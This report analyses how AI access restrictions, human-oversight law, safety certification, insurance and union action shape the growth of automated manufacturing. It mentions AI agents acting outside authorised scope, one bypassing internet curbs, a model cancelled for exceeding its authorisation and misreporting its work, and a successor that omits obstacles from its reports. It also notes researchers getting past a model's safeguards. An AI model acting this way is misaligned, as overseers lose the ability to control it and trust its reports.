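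Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method in over 99% of cases. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

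This order would have affected a manufacturer more than any other restriction of 2026. The government was concerned about hacking, but customers lost the whole model, including its ability to design a gearbox or schedule a production line. The damage to industry was probably small, because no factory could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

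A plant that depended on such a model would have had no time to prepare, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice. Losing 18 days would set back a two-year construction project by about 2.5% of its schedule. A plant that could not run without the model would lose nearly 5% of a year's output, and possibly some customers.

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept their access, but a plant in Mexico or Germany and a foreign engineer working in Ohio would have lost it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Such controls would be awkward for a multinational manufacturer whose engineers in several countries look after the same production line.

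The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which engineers do whenever they program machines. Fable passes a blocked request to an older model. This is convenient for someone writing a report, but less so for a factory that has tested one model and suddenly gets another.

Suppose the safeguards wrongly block one harmless request in a thousand. If an AI made one decision every fifteen minutes, or 96 a day, the older model would replace it about once every ten days. If it made one every second, this would happen about 86 times a day. Factories that left routine control to small single-task programs would mostly avoid the problem.

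### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI's restrictions in the autumn came from fear of hacking and doubts about how its models behaved. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the company paused GPT-6 Astra in August over safety concerns and released it in early September. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

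OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "over the coming days". A wait of a few days hardly matters to a factory. OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but most manufacturers have no use for those.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced another pause, after developers reported several cases of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Tool use means acting through other software, which is how a general-purpose AI would move a valve or order steel. Taken literally, the wording could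 also have covered customers' use of these models, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes only a brief pause in training, which OpenAI ended after cutting off the models' internet access.

If a developer stopped customers from using tools with its model, factories would suffer more than offices. An engineer could still ask the model for a drawing and work from it, but a plant that let the model adjust its equipment would have to return to manual control.

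In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Manufacturers would need that ability to run plants unattended, but the cancellation protected them at least as much as it delayed them, since few plant managers would want an AI that exceeded its instructions and reported its work unreliably.

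The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due.

### Wider access since October

Since October, developers have generally made their best models cheaper and more widely available, while keeping or tightening the limits on their use for hacking. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, to developers and paying ChatGPT users, even though it also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

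Business customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra from its first day, at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model's limits on hacking are so strict that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra also leaves obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In a factory, it might report a repair as finished without mentioning that a valve had stuck. OpenAI gave this weakness as a reason for cancelling the model's predecessor, and the model on sale still has some of it.

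Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November and cut its price by 20%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards block about 55% fewer requests than in Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, is still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives an idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for other users. On a test of computer-based scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference comes from tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards would probably intervene even less often in ordinary manufacturing, which has less to do with biology.

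The public models can also do some industrial work. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with simulated robots, compared with 27.6% for the version Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. Anthropic ran the test itself, and simulated robots don't wear out or drop real parts. Fable 5.2 also worked with the circuit-board maker Diode to design three electronic devices, all of which worked without electrical changes. GPT-6.2 Astra produced complete drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Designing a toy car is much simpler than running a car factory, but both companies let their customers use these models for engineering work.

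### Would a developer keep its best model?

The investor Martin Casado predicted in April that soon only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them, while everyone else would get smaller versions. Casado had reason to worry because he was on the board of Cursor, which bought Anthropic's models and competed with its programming tool. By August, The Information had run the headline "Will Anthropic and OpenAI Stop Selling Their Best AI to Businesses?", according to Faster, Please!

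The two companies' releases in November suggest that they had not stopped, but don't settle the question, because outsiders can't see how good the unreleased models are. Developers use models before selling them. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had Fable 5.2 for some time before its release. It also reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of its AI progress, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

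A developer can sell a model and still gain an advantage from using it in its own research, as long as rival laboratories don't get the same benefit. Anthropic's limit on building AI software and hardware is aimed at those rivals, so the company can protect a research advantage and still sell to other businesses, such as cement makers.

Withholding a model from all customers would be expensive. The Decoder, citing The Information, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion in June, or about $4 billion a month. If a quarter of that business moved to a competitor with a better public model, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion a month. It might accept the loss if internal use were worth more, particularly while computing power is scarce. It would lose fewer customers if its competitors also withheld their best models.

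A developer could also use its model to compete with its customers. Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners in a new design tool, then added features that competed with their products, and Figma pulled out. Customers also worry about the engineers whom developers send to help them install AI. Semafor warns that these engineers will learn how manufacturers, banks and retailers operate, which could help a developer compete with those businesses later. The data that customers send could also help a developer compete with them. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, so that it could investigate misuse. A chemical company's data could include a secret recipe.

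Physical production is harder for an AI developer to take over than legal or design services, which need mainly staff and computers. A developer needs a steelworks to sell steel, so for now it can probably earn more by charging steelmakers for AI than by competing with them. A company that already owns an AI laboratory and factories, as SpaceX does, has more reason to keep a good industrial model for itself.

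### A four-month lag and a two-year factory

Once a manufacturer has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't switch it off. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a developer announced in January that it had a model that could run a factory, but refused to sell it, manufacturers could expect an open-weight equivalent in about May.

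A four-month wait would have little effect on a factory that takes two years to build. If the AI had to design the whole plant before any other work could start, the project would take 28 months instead of 24. But if the owner needed the AI only to program and test the machines, starting in month 18, the wait would cause no delay. By then, open-weight models would match the best closed models of month 14, which would probably be much better than the one the owner originally couldn't buy.

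The table shows how this changes with longer lags. The last column assumes that output would otherwise double every year and that the whole economy had to wait for open-weight models before it could start growing.

| Lag of open-weight models | Delay if the project needs AI from the start | Delay if it needs AI from month 6 | Delay if it needs AI from month 18 | Output at any later date, compared with no lag |
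|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | None | None | 79% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | None | 50% |
| 24 months | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months | 25% |

If the lag between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, open-weight models would improve as fast as closed ones, so the restriction would postpone growth without slowing it.

But factories might have to wait longer than four months, because Epoch AI's estimate compares models that developers have announced. If a laboratory used a model privately for three months first, open-weight models would be about seven months behind what the laboratory could do. Benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it would be in a factory, where a model has to handle unusual faults.

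Withholding the best models could lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model on the output of a better one, as xAI did with OpenAI's models. If laboratories stopped selling their best models, imitators would have less output to train on. Governments could also discourage companies from using foreign open-weight models.

Many plants would spend longer testing a model than waiting for an open-weight model to match it. A plant that tested every new model for six months, as long as the trials at Yokkaichi, would be six months behind the frontier with a closed model and ten months behind with an open-weight one. It could also test both and run the closed model, keeping the open-weight one ready in case it lost access.

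## Must a person stay in charge, and what does that cost in speed?

A manufacturer that has bought and tested a capable AI may still have to keep a person in charge of it. Some rules require a person who can step in, some require the machine to reach a safe state by itself, and some only hold someone responsible for any harm. The difference affects how fast production can grow, because engineers can copy an automatic shutdown into every new plant, whereas qualified people take years to train.

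### Article 14 and the stop button

The most explicit requirement is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which says that people must be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

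Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. Nor does it limit how many machines one person may oversee or require that person to be on site. A company could argue that one person in a distant control room is enough for a packing line, though a regulator might not accept the same argument for a furnace.

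Much industrial AI falls outside Article 14 because it isn't high-risk. AI in a machine or other regulated product is high-risk only if EU law requires an independent assessment of that product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give industrial examples of safety components, such as a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell and a program that shuts equipment down when pressure is about to rise out of control. Software meant only to improve efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people or property. For example, a program that tunes a gas boiler to save fuel would count if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

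By this test, a European copy of the Yokkaichi program would probably not be high-risk, because it saves steam while separate alarms and shutdown systems protect the plant. If the owner removed those systems and relied on the program instead, it probably would be high-risk.

A separate rule covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this rule a "narrow gateway". In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, AI that senses water pressure is high-risk, but AI that forecasts electricity demand is not. AI that warns grid operators of a coming outage isn't high-risk either, partly because the operators decide what to do. If the operators let the same software switch loads by itself, Article 14 would probably apply.

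Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, doesn't cover the decision to build another factory, because an AI that ordered a new steelworks would not be a safety component. Yet letting an AI decide on its own to expand production gives up more human oversight than any other kind of delegation. Company law is a weak substitute. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, so the board would at least have to answer for what the AI ordered.

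### Later dates and a separate path for machinery

The duties in Article 14 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They are now due to apply to infrastructure on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and to safety components of regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

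A developer that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption is more useful for robots whose software stays the same for years. A robot maker that adopted a new frontier model every few months could lose the exemption with its first update.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, explains that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes. Pressure equipment, which is common in chemical plants, stays directly under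 the AI Act.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a certification company, says the Regulation doesn't define that phrase technically. Engineers could therefore disagree about whether it covers a program that learned in a simulator and stopped learning before anyone installed it.

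CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* describes the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine as someone who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, but doesn't have to drive it. The Regulation also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", as quoted by Certifico. Watching a reliable machine for eight hours takes that kind of concentration, so designers will have to rely on alerts.

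### Rules that ask for a safe state

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires builders and installers to assess the dangers and make sure that a robot slows down or stops before it can hurt someone, or stays behind a barrier. Every robot needs an emergency stop, but the standard doesn't require anyone to stand next to the robot.

Process plants follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its version for the process industries. Engineers identify each dangerous event, decide how reliably the plant must prevent it, and install sensors, logic and valves that automatically bring the process to a safe state. This equipment is usually separate from the equipment that controls production. A shutdown system that acts only in emergencies must fail less than one time in ten at the lowest of the four reliability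 levels, and less than one time in a hundred at the next. Safety engineers commonly assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten, so they don't rely on people alone to prevent the worst accidents.

American rules are more often written for plants with human operators. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have written procedures that assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The same process-safety rule requires companies to review the safety effects of a change in technology before making it, and a new version of the AI that runs a plant would probably need such a review. US nuclear rules have long gone further, requiring a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

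| Rule | What it mainly demands | Could a plant run with nobody on site? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person who can override and stop the system | Probably, with remote oversight |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A safe machine, plus supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Probably, with remote supervision |
| ISO 10218:2025 | A safe state | Yes |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | A safe state of proven reliability | Yes |
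| OSHA process-safety rule | Qualified operators and documented reviews | Difficult, though a remote control room might be enough |
| US employers' general duty to protect workers | A responsible party | Yes |

Workplace law has much less effect in an empty factory because it protects employees. Environmental and accident rules still protect the neighbours. These rules leave considerable room for unattended factories, provided somebody can intervene remotely and the machines stop safely.

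### Why a controller that learns is hard to certify

A conventional plant controller follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. For critical equipment, they can also prove mathematically that the controller will never enter a forbidden state. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) covers such proofs in a case study involving the physics laboratories CERN and GSI. A controller that learned its behaviour may have millions of parameters and no readable rules. At Yokkaichi, engineers who couldn't explain the program's behaviour trained it further. More training may improve the behaviour without making the program easier to prove safe.

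Testing alone takes far too long to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. For a safety function that works continuously, the second-lowest level in IEC 61508 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a system has run for *N* hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. Showing a rate below one in a million this way would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years. Even if the Yokkaichi program had run unchanged for four years without a dangerous failure, that record would show, with the same confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once every 16 months.

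A thousand plants running the same program could collect three million hours of operation in about four months, so certification might become easier as AI spreads. But the plants would have to be similar, because a controller that is safe in one distillation column may not be safe in another. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses that an argument for a system's safety only makes sense for the larger system around it and the conditions in which it works. Retraining the controller also weakens the evidence, because the earlier hours were collected with a different program.

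Engineers can avoid certifying the learned program by surrounding it with simpler equipment. The program adjusts the process within fixed limits, and a certified controller takes over or shuts the plant down if it goes beyond them. This arrangement, which is roughly the one used at Yokkaichi, lets a plant use AI long before anyone can prove the AI safe.

Shutting down is expensive and sometimes destructive. A glass furnace, for example, can be ruined if it goes cold. The arrangement also becomes more complicated when the AI runs in a distant data centre. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that existing standards weren't written for this kind of remote control, and that nobody has worked out how to certify the handover between the data centre and the local controller.

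Certification would delay every new plant that needed its own safety case. A shared design would reduce the delay, because assessors could approve the standard parts once and check only what differs at each plant.

### Liability and insurance

Even where no rule requires it, a company may keep a person in charge because of what an accident would cost. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers that, until official standards for the Machinery Regulation appear, they must assess risks against current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. AI technology changes every few months, so a maker can't easily know when it has done enough.

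Liability law in both the EU and the United States gives robot makers a reason to demand that their customers keep somebody watching the machines. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology is so complicated that proving one would be excessively difficult. In the United States, an injured worker usually gets compensation from the employer without proving fault and can't sue the employer, but can sue the maker of the machine.

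Insurers may also demand that a person stay in charge. Suppose a plant is worth $500 million and has a one in 2,000 chance of being destroyed in any year. Covering that risk costs $250,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the plant ran unattended and the insurer couldn't rule out a risk of one in 500, the cover would cost $1 million a year. Keeping one person on watch day and night at $30 an hour costs $262,800 a year, so the owner would save money by doing so, as long as the insurer believed that this restored the lower risk.

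The difference would shrink as insurers gathered claims data from unattended plants, unless many plants used the same AI. If failures at 1,000 such plants were independent, an insurer would expect to pay for one destroyed plant every two years. If one fault in a shared model could destroy them all at once, the average loss might be the same, but the insurer could owe $500 billion after a single event. It would probably limit how many plants with the same model it covered. Having an operator in each plant would reassure the insurer only if operators could act before the damage was done.

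Liability could later discourage human control instead of encouraging it. Once an AI has a much better record than human operators, a company that lets an operator override the AI may have to explain why.

### One human task in twenty

Suppose 100 workers make 100 pumps a day, and machines take over 95% of their work. Making 100 pumps a day then takes five people. If the other 95 can also do the remaining work, the company can make 2,000 pumps a day before it needs another worker. In general, if people must still do a share *s* of the work, output can grow to 1/*s* times its starting level before workers run short.

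| Share of work that must stay human | Highest output (start = 1) | Time to reach it if output doubles every year | Time to reach it if output doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 20 | 4.3 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 years | 30 years |

Growth doesn't slow until output reaches the ceiling set by human labor. After that, output can keep doubling every year only if the share of the work done by people halves every year. Binder expects that people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold.

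The formula assumes that everyone can do the remaining work. If only a quarter of the workers could qualify for it, a human share of 5% would allow output to grow fivefold instead of twentyfold. But workers could also come from the rest of the economy. Doing 5% of the work in American manufacturing takes about 635,000 people. If the whole US workforce of roughly 160 million were available and able to do this work, manufacturing could grow about 250-fold, though builders, miners and power companies would want many of the same people.

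Adding people also doesn't speed up tasks that take a fixed amount of time, such as testing a controller through a winter.

### From 10 machines to 320

Now suppose the task that must stay human is oversight, and the number of supervisors doesn't change. If each supervisor watches 10 machines at first and the number of machines doubles every year, each must watch 320 after five years and 10,240 after ten. The time a supervisor has for each machine in an eight-hour shift falls from 48 minutes to 90 seconds after five years and less than three seconds after ten.

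Requests for help would overwhelm the supervisor sooner than that. If each machine needed five minutes of attention once a shift, 10 machines would take 50 minutes and 320 would take nearly 27 hours. To keep the supervisor's workload at 50 minutes a shift, each of the 320 machines could need help only once every 32 shifts on average. That is possible if the machines improve quickly, though many could still need help at the same moment.

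Whether one person can oversee 320 machines depends on what the person is supposed to do. One person can't approve each action the machines take. A single button can stop all 320 as easily as 10, but the person has to know when to press it. The person can also find common defects by auditing a random sample of products. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of products, whether the factory makes ten thousand products or ten million. Finding a fault that affects one product in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 checks, so audits are poor at catching the rare defects that cause disasters.

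Companies would probably use another AI to decide which problems the human supervisor sees. This saves time, but the supervisor can't correct a problem that the second AI misses. The danger is greatest if the second AI is a version of the model it checks, because both may make the same mistakes. A separate system with its own sensors would be a better check.

People also lose the skills they need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators to handle rare failures, the hardest part of the job, but removes the daily practice that would prepare them. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". A supervisor who has 90 seconds per machine and hasn't run one by hand for years could satisfy an inspector and still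 fail to prevent an accident.

A law could protect the quality of oversight by setting a fixed ratio of supervisors to robots. Binder's model reaches 20 million robots after about four years. One supervisor for every 10 robots would mean two million on duty at any moment, which would require 8.8 million people working normal hours, or about 70% of today's manufacturing workforce. A country could manage that, but if the number of robots then doubled every year, supervision would require 140 million people after four more years and more than the entire workforce a year later.

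A fixed ratio would therefore hardly slow the early build-out, but it would eventually cap it. Requiring one person for each plant would restrict growth much less, especially if companies built larger plants. A strict ratio would also give firms a reason to build in countries without such a rule. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) discusses this kind of regulatory arbitrage.

### Does the slowest task govern growth?

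Economists make a more general version of this argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold production back "weak links". If a factory can cast and assemble any number of pumps but its inspectors can test only 100 a day, faster casting doesn't help it sell more. A paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) made a similar point about AI, but also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

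How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can use more of a plentiful task to make up for a scarce one. At σ = 0, they need every task in fixed proportions. If tasks that account for a share *a* of costs became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *a*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, doing this for all software work (about 2% of the economy) would raise output by less than 2%, and doing it for half of all human work (about a third of the economy) would raise output by less than a fifth.

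The formula assumes that workers stay in their jobs, but Binder replies that they would move. The table uses the same model to show how many times larger output becomes in each case. Both cases assume that machines take over 95% of tasks at no cost, and that the other 5% initially account for 5% of both costs and workers.

| How producers combine tasks | Nobody changes jobs | Everyone moves to the remaining 5% |
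|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 20 |
| Some substitution (σ = 0.3) | 3.6 | 72 |

Moving everyone to the scarce tasks puts 20 times as many people on them, which multiplies output by 20 with or without substitution. Binder's twentyfold limit applies when proportions are fixed. If some substitution is possible, producers can also redesign their products and methods to need less of the scarce work, which raises the limit further.

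Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future let workers change tasks. Growth in those simulations is slow mainly because machines take over the remaining tasks gradually. In the version based on the past performance of American business, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. In the version based on the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

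The historical figures are uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti label their draft preliminary. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the lowest gap consistent with the business data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that automating everything leads to explosive growth, so much of their dispute is about how soon the last tasks will be automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*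 (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what the post presents as Jones's fastest scenario.

Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes services such as teaching, nursing and sport, whereas Binder forecasts physical output. He argues that a shortage of babysitters or singers doesn't stop anyone from building steelworks. Physical output could double several times while income grew much more slowly, because people would spend a growing share of their money on services that only people could provide.

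Binder's reply is convincing for work that many people can learn quickly, such as fitting a cable behind a panel while an AI gives instructions through an earpiece. It is weaker for work that requires scarce expertise or a licence, because most people who lose other jobs won't be able to do it soon enough. The weak-links argument is strongest when every product needs the task, few people can do it, and nobody can redesign production to need less of it.

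A law requiring a fixed ratio of human overseers to machines would meet the first and third conditions, and strict qualifications for the overseers would meet the second. The law would reserve oversight for people however good the machines became, so Binder's expectation that people will automate the final tasks would not apply to it. Lawmakers would have to relax the ratio to raise the ceiling, and every company that had reached its limit would ask them to.

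## Can workers and unions stop the machines?

Even without a law to keep people in production, workers can strike until their employer agrees to limit the machines. In 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea became the first at a global carmaker to openly oppose humanoid robots on production lines, according to The Korea Herald. Its strikes reduced the company's output by tens of thousands of cars and won its members more money, but no veto over robots.

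### Sixty hours of strikes at Hyundai

Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In early January 2026 Hyundai presented Atlas at a trade show in Las Vegas and said it would use the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. On 22 January its Korean union announced that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without an agreement between management and workers (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). The union also complained that Hyundai was moving production to Georgia, where the company plans to raise capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028.

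President Lee Jae Myung compared such resistance to the Luddites' and suggested that the threat might be a bargaining tactic. In the wage talks that opened in May, the union demanded a later retirement age and a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, as well as guaranteed jobs and working conditions "related to AI". On 24 June, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). A day later, a state labour committee suspended its mediation, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

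The strikes at Hyundai began in July and included a full strike on 21 August, the first in a decade. The day and evening shifts each struck for 60 hours, so the production lines stopped for 120 hours in total. Industry estimates in the Korea JoongAng Daily put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives the company's own figure as more than 1 trillion won.

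Hyundai and the union reached a deal on 25 August, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that 61.5% of those voting approved it six days later. The union valued the pay rise, bonuses and shares at 40.84 million won per member for the year. Hyundai agreed to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes, to hire 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028, and to drop claims for 21 billion won against the union.

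On robots, Hyundai promised to share information about new technologies and to respond to industrial change jointly with the union. Reuters, which saw the text, reported in The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes* that the two sides will discuss employment when the company launches new businesses. Both also agreed that Hyundai needs AI and robotics to stay competitive. The reported terms are far from "not a single robot", but they don't prevent the union from striking again if the discussions fail.

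The Korean journalists 권 and 황 (2026) describe the deal in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* as a compromise that traded the pace of the factory's conversion against job security. If so, the security is modest, since the 500 new workers equal 1.3% of the union's membership and Hyundai needs some of them anyway to fill gaps on its lines.

The deal did not change Hyundai's plans for Georgia, where the company faces no union resistance. On 21 September Boston Dynamics opened a centre there in which Atlas robots practise picking up car parts and putting them in order for assembly, according to tv3.lt's *Robotai ateina į automobilių gamyklas*. Hyundai intends to put up to 25,000 of the robots into its own and Kia's factories around the world, and even a complete union victory in Korea would not have kept the first of them out of Georgia. The strikes were also about bonuses and retirement,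 so it is impossible to tell how many of the 60 strike hours were about robots.

### Eight months, if a robot replaces three people

The union based its fears on a cost comparison. A worker earns about 100 million won a year, so filling one position around the clock takes three workers and costs 300 million won. Industry estimates put the price of an Atlas robot at about 200 million won and its upkeep at 14 million won a year. Replacing three workers would save 286 million won a year, and the robot would pay for itself in a little over eight months.

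The answer depends heavily on how many people one robot can replace. The last column adds an installation cost of three times the robot's price, the ratio used earlier for robots in general.

| Workers replaced by one robot | Saving per year after upkeep | Payback, robot only | Payback with installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 million won | 8 months | 2 years 10 months |
| 2 | 186 million won | 13 months | 4 years 4 months |
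| 1 | 86 million won | 2 years 4 months | 9 years 4 months |

The top row doesn't apply to Hyundai for now. The company runs a day shift and an evening shift, so each position on the line employs two people. The robot could replace a third worker only if Hyundai found buyers for the cars a night shift would make. *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026) reports a market estimate that Atlas could pay for itself within two years. The calculation gives roughly the same result if the robot replaces one worker whose full cost, with benefits, is 130 million won.

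To replace even one worker, a robot has to match a person's speed and do everything the job includes, such as freeing a jammed part or noticing a scratched door. In one of the longest trials so far, a Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's South Carolina plant worked 1,250 hours in 11 months, about two thirds of a full-time worker's hours, and mostly moved parts. Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer at Kyonggi University, told The Korea Herald that the Atlas robot might soon master one or two tasks, but that replacing skilled workers on a large scale would take something close to AGI, which he thinks is probably decades away.

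Chang's objection is a good reason to doubt the calculation for 2028, but the union can take little reassurance from it if AGI arrives sooner. With AGI controlling the robot, only its physical limits and the number of shifts would keep it from replacing two or three people.

### What the dockworkers got in writing

American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts obtained a written ban. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed the ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 and signed a six-year contract with the employers in March 2025. The contract covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and runs until 30 September 2030.

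The full text, published by the employers' alliance USMX, treats different machines differently:

| Technology | Rule until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Forbidden. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction" |
| Remotely operated cranes between ship and shore | Forbidden at every port |
| New remotely operated cranes in the storage yard | Permitted, with at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time |
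| Automation or AI for clerical work | Forbidden |
| Other new technology | Permitted once the two sides agree on staffing and job protection, or an arbitrator decides |

The definition of full automation is narrow, so if the contract had only the first rule, an employer could keep one person at a screen and argue that the terminal was not devoid of human interaction. The rules on cranes and clerks do more to protect jobs. Clerks must check every truck at the gate by eye and in real time, not from a recording.

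The rule on yard cranes fixes the ratio of people to machines. If a law imposed such a ratio on robots, it would eventually cap growth. Suppose one remote operator could safely handle four cranes. A terminal with 40 cranes would need 10 operators on duty, but the contract requires 40 during its busiest hours, plus one more for every crane it adds. Software may still help each operator stack containers faster.

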